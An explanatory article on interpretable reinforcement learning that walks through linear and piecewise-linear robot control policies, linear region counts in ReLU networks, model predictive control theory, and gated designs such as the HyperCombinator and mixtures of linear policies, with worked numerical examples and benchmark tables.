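# Interpretable reinforcement learning with gated linear policies

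## Policies, linear rules and the idea of choosing among them

A gated linear policy is a controller for a robot or another automated agent. It consists of a short list of linear rules and a gate, a function that picks one rule at every moment. Each rule multiplies the agent's measurements by fixed coefficients and adds the results, so a person can read how much each measurement contributed to an action. Most controllers now learned by trial and error are neural networks, which contain thousands of numbers that a person can't read in this way. Researchers who build gated linear policies want to find out how much of a network's performance a few readable rules can keep.

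### Agents, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a numerical signal of success. The program is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and responds with an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. For the simulated robots that dominate this literature, the state is a list of physical quantities such as joint angles and velocities, and the action is a list of torques, one for each motor. Each number in the state is a feature. As Murphy notes in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), control engineers call the agent a controller and the environment a plant, and they speak of costs instead of rewards.

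The agent has to discover by trial which actions are right, because nobody tells it. A simulated cheetah, for example, earns reward for running fast and has to find out which torques produce speed. Rewards also come late. Drawing a leg back may earn nothing at the time but make the next stride possible.

An episode is one run of the task, from a starting state until the robot falls or the time runs out, often after 1,000 steps. The return is the total reward the agent collects in an episode. Published scores are usually this plain sum, but most training algorithms work with a discounted version:

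G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. The agent therefore gains by reaching its goal sooner.

A policy is a function that turns a state into an action. Some policies always give the same action in the same state, while others assign a probability to each possible action and draw one accordingly. Training is the search for a policy with the highest possible expected return.

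### Actors and critics

A single return at the end of a thousand steps carries little information about which of the thousand actions helped. Actor-critic algorithms deal with this by training two functions side by side. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates how good a state or an action is, meaning how much return the agent can expect from there if it continues with its current policy. After every step the algorithm computes an error:

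δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the critic's estimate for the state the agent has just left, r is the reward it received, and V(s′) is the estimate for the state it has reached. A positive δ means the step went better than the critic predicted. The algorithm uses this error to correct the critic and, as *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes, to improve the actor, making an action more likely when δ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

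The critic does not affect the agent's behavior after training, so only the actor has to be simple for the agent to be readable. Wabartha and Pineau (2024) note in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies* that the critic for their gated linear policy, the HyperCombinator, can be as complex a neural network as the task requires without making the policy harder to read. *SMoSE* (Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) also combines a readable actor with an ordinary neural critic.

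Both teams trained their robot controllers with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) described in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*. SAC adds a bonus for randomness to the reward r at each step. The agent maximizes r + αH, where H is the policy's entropy, or how unpredictable its actions are, and α is the weight of the bonus. The bonus keeps the agent exploring, so it is less likely to settle too early on one way of moving. A standard SAC actor is a neural network that outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve, from which the agent draws its action. Each update shifts that curve toward actions to which the critic assigns high values. SAC also stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly, so it needs less new experience, and the 2018 version adjusts α automatically during training. To build a readable agent, Wabartha and Pineau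 replaced the network that computes the mean and kept the rest of the algorithm.

### One linear rule

The simplest readable actor is a linear policy. It computes each action as a weighted sum of the features:

action = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The coefficients w₁, w₂ and so on stay the same in every state, and b is a constant. Take a cart that balances a pole, with two features: the pole's lean to the right in radians, and the speed at which it is tipping to the right, in radians per second. Suppose that training has produced the rule

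force = 8 × lean + 2 × tipping speed

with the force in newtons and positive values pushing the cart to the right. If the pole leans 0.10 radians to the right but is already swinging back at 0.30 radians per second, the lean contributes 0.8 newtons and the speed contributes −0.6. The cart gets a gentle push of 0.2 newtons. The coefficient 8 also answers a question about states that have not occurred: every further 0.1 radians of lean adds 0.8 newtons, whatever the speed. A robot with several motors needs one such row of coefficients per motor, so 17 features and six motors make a table of 102 numbers.

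The size of a coefficient depends on its feature's units. If lean were measured in degrees, the 8 in this rule would become about 0.14 and the cart would behave the same. Coefficients are therefore comparable only when the features share a common scale. Scale also affects training. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) consider one feature that ranges from 90 to 100 and another that ranges from −1 to 1. An equal change to both coefficients affects the action far more through the first feature. They rescaled every feature by its running mean and standard deviation, and could not train a linear policy for a simulated humanoid without this step.

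Surprisingly, such policies could control complex robots. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained them on six robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and compared the scores with published results for neural networks. They also tried an intermediate design that passes the features through random sine waves before taking the weighted sum.

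| Simulated robot | Linear policy | Linear in random sine waves | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| Cheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy clearly beat the network on the Swimmer, came within one percent of it on the Hopper and the Humanoid, and trailed it by 14 percent on the Cheetah. It also trained up to 20 times faster. These linear scores were measured without random noise in the actions. With noise they are lower, and the Ant score drops to 3,980. The sine-wave design beat the network on five of the six robots, but its coefficients apply to random waves rather than joint angles, so most of the readability is lost.

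Mania and colleagues also simplified the training, using a form of random search that needs no critic. The method nudges all the coefficients in a random direction and runs an episode, then nudges them the opposite way and runs another. After a batch of these pairs, it moves the coefficients toward the nudges that scored better. It found linear policies for the Humanoid with average returns above 11,500, the highest reported at the time.

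### Where one rule falls short

Some of these scores make every kind of policy look better than it is. Mania and colleagues point out that the Humanoid task gives 5 points for each step without a fall, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps scores nearly 5,000. The 6,440 and 6,482 in the table therefore reflect much less walking than they seem to. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht suggested that success on these benchmarks has more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning a sensible way to walk.

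Stronger neural baselines such as SAC also changed the comparison. After ten million steps on HalfCheetah, random search over linear policies scored 5,024, while SAC scored about 11,500. The linear policies stayed slightly ahead of SAC on the Hopper and the Walker, but training on the Walker was unreliable. When Mania and colleagues repeated it from 100 random seeds, only 20 percent of the runs succeeded, compared with about 70 percent for the other robots.

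Rajeswaran and colleagues found a further weakness of linear policies when they made the tasks harder. Because each robot starts close to its normal gait in the standard tasks, both linear policies and neural networks trained on them can fail after a small push. When the team retrained the Walker from varied starting positions, some flat on the ground, the linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than that of the neural network or the best sine-wave policy. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, a 2018 study of how trained agents cope with new conditions, calls reliance on simple linear models unrealistic for tasks with highly complex dynamics.

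The cart and pole show why one linear rule may not be enough. Suppose the pole starts at rest, hanging straight down, and the agent must swing it up before balancing it. The lean is now 3.14 radians, and the rule that balanced the pole well pushes the cart to the right with 25 newtons for as long as the pole hangs there. Other coefficients might start the swing, but they would be poor at balancing. An agent avoids this conflict if it has one linear rule for swinging, another for balancing, and a way to choose between them, and a person can still read the rule behind each action.

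### Three routes to an explanation

One could also train a large neural network to swing up a pole and explain the network's behavior afterwards. Wabartha and Pineau distinguish three ways to get an explanation, according to what produces it.

A post-hoc method keeps the network as the controller and adds a separate explainer, such as a program that estimates which features mattered most for an action. The agent loses no performance, but the explanation doesn't come from the function that controls the robot, so it may not match what that function does. Vincze and colleagues consider this especially dangerous when an agent has learned the wrong goal, because a plausible explanation can persuade observers that the agent chooses correct actions for the right reasons.

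Distillation trains a network first and then fits a simple model to copy its actions. The simple model then controls the robot, so its coefficients or branches describe how the robot's actions are actually chosen. Copying is the weak point, because a slightly wrong torque puts the robot in a posture that rarely or never occurred under the network's control. The copy has few examples of such postures, so its next error may be larger. Wabartha and Pineau tried distillation on a simulated cheetah, and their copies failed to make it run.

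With functional interpretability, the policy itself is simple and is trained directly on reward, so there is no second model that could describe it inaccurately. However, the policy can represent a narrower range of behaviors, and training can become unstable when the policy contains discrete choices, such as which rule to use.

The best-known case for this last approach is Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019). Rudin argues that a separate explanation cannot be entirely faithful, because one that matched the original model everywhere would make that model unnecessary, and one that is right 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time. Rudin also calls it a myth that simple models must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features.

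The argument about faithfulness carries over to robots, but the claim about accuracy is less secure there. Rudin's main examples are predictions from structured records, such as rearrest risk and failures in New York's electrical grid. A robot's features are meaningful in the same sense, yet the gap between scores of 5,024 and 11,500 on HalfCheetah suggests that using a single linear rule can greatly reduce performance. Gated linear policies are meant to recover most of that loss while keeping the rules few enough to read.

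### From mixtures of experts to gated linear policies

The idea of choosing among simple models predates its use in robot control. In 1991, Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton described mixtures of experts, in which a gate learns to divide a problem among several smaller models while each model learns its part.

Akrour, Veiga and colleagues brought linear policies into this scheme in *Regularizing Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2018). They matched the performance of deep reinforcement learning on several control tasks with typically fewer than ten linear policies. A neural gate chose among the policies at random, with probabilities that became more concentrated during training. The researchers mainly wanted to limit how complex the learned behavior could become, but they also noted that simple parts would be easier to analyze before a robot ran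 them.

Wabartha and Pineau designed the HyperCombinator to be readable. They presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023, in *Piecewise Linear Parametrization of Policies for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and published the full version at ICLR in 2024. Its gate selects exactly one linear rule at each step, in both training and use, but the gate itself is a neural network. In SMOSE, which Vincze and colleagues released in December 2024 and presented at AAAI in 2025, both the gate and the rules are linear.

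## Why the number of linear pieces matters

An agent that uses one linear rule to swing a pole up and another to balance it has a piecewise-linear policy. Its action is a different linear function of the features in each region of the state space. Most neural-network policies also have this form, but they have so many regions that a list of their rules would be useless to a reader.

### Rules and regions

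In the notation of Wabartha and Pineau, lightly simplified, a piecewise-linear policy is

π(x) = θₖ · x whenever x lies in region ωₖ, for k = 1, …, K

Here x is the list of features, θₖ is a list of coefficients, and θₖ · x is the sum of the features weighted by those coefficients. The regions ω₁ to ω_K form a partition, so every state lies in exactly one of them, and an assignment function a(x) returns the region that contains x. Mathematicians call a rule affine if it also adds a constant, but writers on neural networks usually call both kinds linear.

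The readability of such a policy depends on the number of distinct rules and the complexity of the partition. Each rule adds a list of coefficients that a person has to read, and a more complex partition makes it harder to tell which rule applies in a given state.

A policy with few rules can still make it hard to predict which rule will act. Suppose a policy for the cart and pole has only two rules, and the balancing rule applies whenever the lean is below 0.3 radians. Anyone can read both rules and predict which one will act. If a neural network assigns the states instead, the same two rules might alternate across thousands of scattered regions, and a person who had read both could not easily predict the next switch. Conversely, in a grid with 10,000 cells and a different rule in each, it is easy to find the rule for a given state, but there are too many rules to read.

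### A ReLU network is piecewise-linear

Many control networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Such a unit takes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs relu(z) = max(0, z), so it passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with one feature and two units can compute

f(x) = relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 1)

If x is below 0, both units output zero and f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first unit is active, so f(x) = x. Above 1, both are active, so f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The network therefore has three linear rules, with borders at 0 and 1.

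The activation pattern lists which units are active and which are inactive. In a ReLU network of any size, once this pattern is fixed, every unit outputs either zero or a weighted sum of its inputs. A weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum, so the network's output is a weighted sum of the features. Setting the inactive units to zero and multiplying the remaining weights together gives the rule behind a particular action.

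*Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) uses this fact to rewrite a network as a tree. Each branching point tests whether one unit is active, and each leaf holds the linear function for one activation pattern. The tree for f has four leaves, one of which no input can reach, because x cannot be below 0 and above 1 at once. The tree computes exactly what the network does, but each additional unit doubles the number of leaves, so twenty units give more than a million. Alikhasi and Lelis used only small networks with one hidden layer so that they could examine every part.

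### How regions multiply

Regions multiply fastest when one layer feeds another. Between 0 and 2, the function f rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Doubling its output and passing the result through a second copy gives f(2f(x)), which rises and falls twice. Its rules, from left to right, are

0, 2x, 2 − 2x, 2x − 2, 4 − 2x, 0

with borders at 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. This network has four units and six regions, whereas four units in a single layer can produce at most five regions on one feature. It has only five distinct rules, because the rule 0 applies at both ends.

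*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) generalized this construction. In effect, a layer folds the input onto itself, and the next layer's computation repeats in every fold. With one feature and two layers of 64 units, the first layer can make 64 folds and the second can make 65 regions in each, for a total of 64 × 65 = 4,160 regions. A single layer of 128 units can make at most 129. The maximum grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with their width. For 17 features and two layers of 1,024 units, the same construction gives more than 10⁶⁶ regions.

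A network reaches such numbers only with suitable weights, so they do not describe a typical trained agent. Finding the true number for a given network is hard, partly because researchers define a region in different ways. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, identify six definitions in common use. In their example, a six-unit network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) has three distinct linear rules (0, −x and −y) but seven activation patterns. Counting patterns can therefore overstate the number of rules.

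Stargalla and colleagues also proved that counting regions exactly is intractable under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. With more layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region can be hard. Studies of trained agents avoid the problem by counting only the regions that an agent passes through.

### What trained agents use

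In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Kim and colleagues (2022) made such counts for four simulated robots. They used Proximal Policy Optimization, a common alternative to SAC, to train policies in 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 units in one to four layers. They then joined the successive states of an episode with straight lines and recorded every border the lines crossed.

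The number of linear pieces was far below the theoretical maximum. A long straight line through the state space crossed about as many borders between pieces as the network had units, and this count hardly changed during training. Depth made only a moderate difference.

The team had expected training to produce finer regions where the agent spends its time, since finer regions allow finer control. The density of regions along the trained cheetah agent's path did increase, but only by about 50 percent, and paths produced by random actions had a similar density. The team also tried SAC on networks of up to 256 units, and the results differed early in training but were similar after that. The number of regions therefore seems to depend more on the size of the network than on the task, so it is possible that far fewer regions would be enough.

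Wabartha and Pineau counted the linear functions that a SAC agent used on Cheetah run, a task from the DeepMind Control Suite. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the agent used about 950 different linear functions. It switched to a new one at almost every step, even though running is repetitive and should favor reuse.

They call this network small in the main text, but their listed settings give it two layers of 1,024 units. Its size may explain why it so rarely returned to a region. Cohan and colleagues saw repeat visits, which they attribute to the cheetah's cyclic gait, but their largest network had 256 units. If the number of borders grows in proportion to the number of units, a network with 2,048 units divides the same stride much more finely, so two similar postures are less likely to fall in the same region.

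With 950 linear functions per episode, a single coefficient explains very little. The balancing rule for the cart and pole predicted the effect of extra lean in every state, but a coefficient from the SAC network predicts the effect of a change in its input only within its own region, which the agent usually leaves at the next step.

The count is an imperfect measure of complexity because it treats two functions as different even if their coefficients are almost equal. All the functions in a network share the same weights, and crossing a border usually switches just one unit on or off, so many of the 950 may be near-duplicates. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that the functions share weights, but argue that a person who wanted to know every way the agent could respond would still have to list them all.

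### Smaller networks and sparser weights

The obvious remedy is a smaller network. Wabartha and Pineau trained SAC on Cheetah run with actors of one, two or three layers and widths from 2 to 256 units. They trained ten agents per design, each from a different random seed, and ran each agent for ten episodes.

Networks that used fewer functions performed worse. To reach an average return of 700, a network needed at least 200 different functions per episode, so each one applied for about five steps. Networks that used 100 functions or fewer barely passed 600, while the more complex ones reached about 800. The designer also cannot set the number of functions directly. The network's width and depth limit how many regions it can have, but the designer learns how many the agent uses only after training.

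The researchers also tried an L1 penalty, which pushes weights toward zero by adding λ times the sum of their absolute values to the training loss. They hoped that a network with many zero weights would use fewer functions.

| Actor network | Penalty λ | Average return | Different functions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 1,024 units | 0.0000001 | 822.6 | 962.1 |
| Two layers of 1,024 units | 0.000001 | 760.7 | 965.9 |
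| Two layers of 1,024 units | 0.00001 | 814.8 | 917.4 |
| Two layers of 1,024 units | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| One layer of 32 units | 0.1 to 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| One layer of 4 units | 0.0000001 | 384.7 | 4.5 |
| One layer of 4 units | 0.000001 | 417.4 | 5.6 |
| One layer of 4 units | 0.00001 | 428.7 | 9.7 |
| One layer of 4 units | 0.0001 | 390.8 | 4.4 |

In the large network, a weak penalty left the count above 900. A penalty ten times stronger left only a single function, and the return fell to almost nothing. A setting in between may be useful, but the experiment did not test one. The 32-unit network is even weaker evidence, because its mildest penalty was 1,000 times stronger than the harshest one used on the other two. Still, there is reason to doubt that any setting would work well, because the penalty acts on the size of the weights, and a network with small weights can have many regions.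 For example, halving all the weights and constants of a layer leaves its borders where they were.

The four-unit networks used fewer than ten linear rules and never averaged a score above 429. The HyperCombinator, limited to eight rules, outscored even the largest SAC networks in this comparison, so ten linear rules can be enough for a running cheetah. A layer of four units can divide the state space with only four straight borders, while the HyperCombinator uses a large neural network to assign states to its rules. Shrinking an ordinary network reduces the number of rules and also simplifies how states are divided among them, and this simpler division may account for much of the lost performance.

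### What control theory predicts

Control engineers worked with piecewise-linear policies long before these experiments, and model predictive control (MPC) gives a reason to expect such policies to work well. MPC uses a mathematical model of a system to plan several steps ahead. At each step, the controller finds the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, applies the first action, and plans again from the new state. In the standard linear-quadratic version, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, the cost is a sum of squares, and states and actions must stay within linear limits.

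A one-step example shows where the pieces come from. Suppose the state is a position x, an action u moves it to x + u, and the cost is (x + u)² + u². The controller wants to end near zero without using much effort. Setting the derivative of the cost to zero gives 2(x + u) + 2u = 0, so the best action is u = −x/2. Now suppose the motor cannot exceed 1 in either direction. The best action is then

u = 1 if x is below −2
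u = −x/2 if x is between −2 and 2
u = −1 if x is above 2

The optimal policy has three linear pieces, and the borders lie where the motor reaches its limit. A longer plan involves more limits, each of which may or may not bind at each future step. For any fixed set of binding limits, finding the best plan means solving linear equations, so the solution is a linear function of the state. The whole optimal policy is therefore piecewise affine.

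This result establishes the form of the best policy, but it does not guarantee that the pieces are few. Karg and Lucia (2018), in *Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, note that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of planned steps and the number of limits. The number of distinct rules can be much smaller. According to *Accelerating MPC by online detection of state space sets* (2020), neighboring regions often share the same rule, and engineers have long merged such regions to save memory. Karg and Lucia count the two separately when they estimate how many numbers a controller has to store:

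h(n + 1) + r(nm + m)

Here h is the number of distinct borders, r the number of distinct rules, n the number of features and m the number of actions. The first term is the size of the partition's description, and the second is the size of the list of rules.

*Exact Learning of Linear Model Predictive Control Laws using Oblique Decision Trees* (Ren, Mao and colleagues, December 2025) connects this theory to readable policies by proving that a decision tree of finite depth can represent any linear MPC policy exactly. Each branching point in an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold, and each leaf in the paper's trees holds a linear rule. The proof relies on every region of the optimal policy having a finite number of flat borders. A branching point can test which side of a border the state is on. After enough tests only one region remains, and the leaf stores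 that region's rule.

The team then trained such trees on 100,000 states for which they had computed the optimal action. Their first test system had two features and an optimal policy with three regions. A tree of depth two matched that policy's performance with no measurable loss. The second had four features, a plan of 17 steps and an optimal policy with 58,227 regions, so an exact tree would need a depth of at least 16. A tree of depth eight, which has at most 256 rules, increased the average tracking error by only 0.46 percent. A neural network increased it by 0.26 percent and trained much faster.

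The second test supports short lists of rules better than the theorem does. An exact copy of the optimal policy would be unreadable, but a policy with less than one percent as many pieces performed almost as well. Even so, 256 rules are too many for most readers, and Ren and colleagues note that trees become harder to interpret as they grow deeper.

### From linear systems to robots

A running robot violates the theorem's assumptions. The effect of a torque depends on the sines and cosines of the joint angles and on products of velocities, so the next state is not a linear function of the current one. Even with a fixed set of binding limits, the equations for the best plan are therefore nonlinear, and the optimal policy is generally curved within each region. A finite set of linear rules can approximate a curve, but the number needed depends on the task and the acceptable error. Ren and colleagues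 leave nonlinear systems to future work.

Their training method is also hard to transfer. They sampled states on a regular grid and solved an optimization problem for each, which is feasible with four features. With 17 features, a grid of only ten values per feature would have 10¹⁷ points. Many robots also have no solver that supplies the optimal action, and the alternative of copying a trained network failed on the cheetah.

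A few rules might be enough for a robot that makes and breaks contact with the ground. *Fast Non-Parametric Learning to Accelerate Mixed-Integer Programming* (2019) explains that in systems that switch between modes, such as touching or not touching a surface, the regions of an optimal policy correspond to sequences of modes. A running robot changes modes whenever a foot lands or lifts, so a handful of rules could plausibly each cover one phase of the stride. However, the number of possible sequences can grow exponentially, and the theory for switching systems assumes linear behavior within each mode.

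Direct evidence comes from one small nonlinear task, in which an underpowered car must first back up one hill to gain the momentum to climb another. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) reduces a trained network for this task to three linear functions that reproduce the back-and-forth strategy. The car has only two features, position and velocity, so it is a much easier case than a cheetah. The number of regions also depends on a setting for the minimum distance between their centers. In another of the paper's examples, raising that distance from 0.3 to 0.6 cut the number from nine to three.

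## How a gated linear policy computes an action

The designer of a HyperCombinator fixes the number of linear rules before training, and a large neural network learns where each rule applies. In simplified notation, the agent's action is

action = tanh(θₖ · x + b), with k = g(x)

Here g is the gate, k is the number of the rule it selects, and θₖ · x is the sum of the features weighted by that rule's coefficients. The constant b, called the bias, is the same for every rule. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1.

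### From features to an action

At every time step, the policy goes through five operations:

1. The features enter the gate, a neural network with one output per rule. For robot control, Wabartha and Pineau gave it three hidden layers of 1,024 units.
2. The gate turns its outputs into a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the position of the highest output and a 0 everywhere else. With eight rules, the vector (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0) selects the sixth.
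3. The vector multiplies a table that holds one row of coefficients per rule. The zeros cancel every row except the selected one.
4. The selected coefficients multiply the features, and the policy adds up the products and the bias.
5. The tanh function squeezes the sum into the range of motor commands that the simulator accepts.

If the robot has several motors, each row of the table contains a set of coefficients for every motor, and b contains one constant per motor. The second operation makes training difficult because a small change in the gate's weights usually leaves the one-hot vector unchanged. The HyperCombinator therefore trains with an approximate gradient.

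For a robot with 17 features and six motors, the readable part of the policy, made up of eight rules and the shared biases, has 822 numbers, while a gate of the size given above has about 2.1 million weights. The gate can use any activation function, including curved ones, because its output is always a one-hot vector, which keeps the sum in the fourth operation linear within each region.

The shared bias makes the rules easier to compare. When all features are zero, every rule produces the same action, so the rules differ only in how they respond to the features. Wabartha and Pineau acknowledge that this reduces flexibility. For example, a controller's best action might be 1 for all positions below −2 and −1 for all positions above 2. Two linear rules with different constants would express this exactly, but a HyperCombinator has only one constant. It can come close with a steep rule, since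 tanh(−2x) exceeds 0.999 for every x below −2, but the rule then has a large coefficient on position where the action hardly depends on it.

Because of tanh, the final action is not linear in the features. Wabartha and Pineau interpret the sum before tanh, much as statisticians interpret the coefficients of a logistic regression. A positive coefficient still means that a larger feature value increases the action, but the increase is smaller when the motor is closer to its limit. Raising the sum from 0 to 0.1 raises the action by about 0.1, whereas raising it from 2.0 to 2.1 raises the action by only about 0.006.

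In a standard SAC actor, one network computes both the mean action and the spread of the exploration noise. Wabartha and Pineau compute the spread in a separate network, so the mean depends only on the gate and the rules. During training, the agent draws a number from a bell curve centered on the selected rule's output, then applies tanh. At evaluation, it drops the spread network and uses only the mean, so the same state always gives the same action. The coefficients therefore fully explain the sum behind a trained agent's action, but during training they explain only the mean of that sum.

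### A worked example

Suppose an agent has one motor, two features with the values 0.2 and −0.4, three rules, and a bias of 0.1.

| Rule | Coefficients | Sum before tanh | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.29 |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | −0.2 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.1 | −0.10 |
| 3 | (0, −1.5) | 0 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | 0.60 |

If the gate's three outputs are 0.69, 0 and 1.95, the third is the highest, so the one-hot vector is (0, 0, 1) and the agent's action is 0.60.

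A person can now break this action down. The second feature contributed 0.6 to the sum, the bias contributed 0.1, and the first feature contributed nothing, although it may have influenced the gate's choice of rule. The table also shows that rule 1 would have produced an action about half as large in the same direction, and rule 2 a small action in the opposite direction.

### What a hard gate buys

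A soft gate could use the same three outputs as weights. The usual method is a softmax, which raises the number e to the power of each output and divides the results by their total. Here it gives weights of about 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Blending the rules in these proportions produces the effective coefficients

0.2 × (2, 0.5) + 0.1 × (−1, 0) + 0.7 × (0, −1.5) = (0.3, −0.95)

and a sum of 0.54 before tanh. No rule in the table has the coefficients (0.3, −0.95). Rule 3 has most of the weight and ignores the first feature, but the blend responds to it. In the next state the weights will be slightly different, and so will the effective coefficients. A person who has read all three rules has still not read the one that acted.

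Predictions based on the effective coefficients can also be wrong. Suppose the first feature rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Its coefficient of 0.3 implies that the sum will rise by 0.03. But the gate also depends on this feature, and its weights might shift to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. The three rules now give 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7, and their blend is 0.53, so the sum has fallen by 0.01. With a hard gate, the weights stay at 0 and 1 throughout a region, so each coefficient gives the exact effect of its feature on the sum within that region.

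Soft gates remain common because they have their own advantages. *SAC-MoE* (2025), which describes a controller for systems that switch between hidden modes, argues that a weighted mixture of experts is more expressive than a policy that activates one expert at a time, because the mixture can combine behaviors from several experts. Blending also makes learning easier. In *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020) considered a policy that finds the closest of a few stored states and takes the action attached to it. They judged this strict choice hard to learn, so they let the agent blend the actions according to distance.

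### The 2018 mixture of linear policies

The closest predecessor of the HyperCombinator is the mixture of linear policies that Akrour and colleagues published in 2018. It grew out of state abstraction, which groups together states that have the same best action so that an agent has fewer distinct situations to learn. Akrour and colleagues loosened this requirement so that the states in a group only have to share a simple policy, such as a linear rule, that performs nearly as well as the best one.

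The groups and the rules depend on each other. Nobody can say which states belong together without knowing the rules, or find the best rule without knowing which states it has to cover. The team therefore learned both at once by making the group's label part of the action. At every step the agent outputs a pair, consisting of a rule number c and a list of motor commands a. The simulator ignores c, so the reward and the next state depend on a alone. The probability of a pair is

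π(c, a | x) = p(c | x) × πc(a | x)

The first factor is the gate, a neural network that ends in a softmax and gives the probability of choosing rule c in state x. The second is the rule, a bell curve whose center is a linear function of the features. Each rule has its own bias, unlike in the HyperCombinator. Here the policy uses the softmax probabilities to draw one rule at random, and only that rule acts. In the worked example, rule 3 would act 70 percent of the time and the other two rules would act the rest of the time. Every action would come from a listed rule, but the same state could produce a firm push in one direction or a gentle push in the other.

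The team trained this policy with PPO. Like other actor-critic algorithms, PPO makes a pair (c, a) more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted, but it removes the incentive to change any probability by more than a set fraction in one update. If rule 2 acted and the result was better than predicted, the gate becomes more likely to select rule 2 in similar states, and rule 2 shifts toward the action it took. Because the choice of rule is itself a random action, the method doesn't need a gradient through a one-hot vector.

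Learning the groups and the rules together is usually harder than training a single network with the same number of weights, so the team set all coefficients to zero at the start and spread the biases across the range of possible actions. Each rule therefore began by giving a different constant command. They also reduced exploration more slowly, because they found that losing it too quickly was the main cause of poor results. Once the gate has settled on a bad division of the states, simple linear rules are unlikely to compensate for it.

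To explore, the gate ignores the softmax with probability ε and picks a rule uniformly at random. If there are four rules and ε is 0.2, even a rule with almost no softmax probability acts in about 5 percent of steps. After each round of training, the algorithm lowers ε and the minimum noise in each rule's motor commands. As the policy becomes nearly deterministic, the gate assigns nearly all the probability to one rule per state, and the partition becomes hard. The design encourages this but doesn't guarantee it. If two rules work equally well, for example, the reward doesn't favor either one. The HyperCombinator's gate picks the highest output throughout training, so its partition is always hard.

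Akrour and colleagues tested the mixture on five tasks from Gym, OpenAI's collection of standard environments. The tasks ranged from an inverted double pendulum, whose action has one dimension, to the Ant, whose action has eight, one for each motor. The team assumed that tasks with more action dimensions are harder, so they set the number of rules in proportion to the number of dimensions. For comparison, they used PPO to train a network with two layers of 64 units, and averaged the results over seven runs.

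On most tasks, half as many rules as action dimensions were enough to match the network, or four rules for the Ant. The Hopper was the exception, needing at least six rules for its three motors, so the number of motors doesn't reliably predict how many rules a task requires. Learning usually slowed down with four times as many rules as action dimensions. The team suggests that each rule then had too few examples to learn from, or that the gate was too small. For the Ant, the gate had to produce 32 outputs from hidden layers of 64 units.

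The last task was closer to practical robotics. A simulated Allegro Hand, a four-fingered robot hand, had to turn a cylinder counterclockwise as far as possible using its index finger and thumb. The agent received ten features: eight joint positions and the average force on each of the two fingertips. Its actions were small adjustments to the eight joints, and its reward was the speed of rotation minus a small penalty for the size of the adjustments. Two linear rules were enough to turn the cylinder well, but the neural network outperformed them by more than it had on the Gym tasks.

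These experiments showed that switching between a few linear rules can compete with a small neural network. But SAC later scored more than twice as high as the best linear policies on HalfCheetah, so matching a modest PPO agent does not mean that a few rules can match the strongest agents. The experiments also did not explain the gate. Akrour and colleagues wrote that a full understanding would require knowing how regular the gate's regions are, and their 2020 paper classifies neural-network gates of this kind as not interpretable.

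### Self-explaining networks and hypernetworks

Two other families of models also multiply features by coefficients that depend on the input, and their formulas look much like the HyperCombinator's. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, define a model of the form

f(x) = θ(x) · h(x)

Here h(x) is either the raw features or a short list of concepts, such as the presence of diagonal strokes in an image of a handwritten digit. A neural network computes new coefficients θ(x) for each input.

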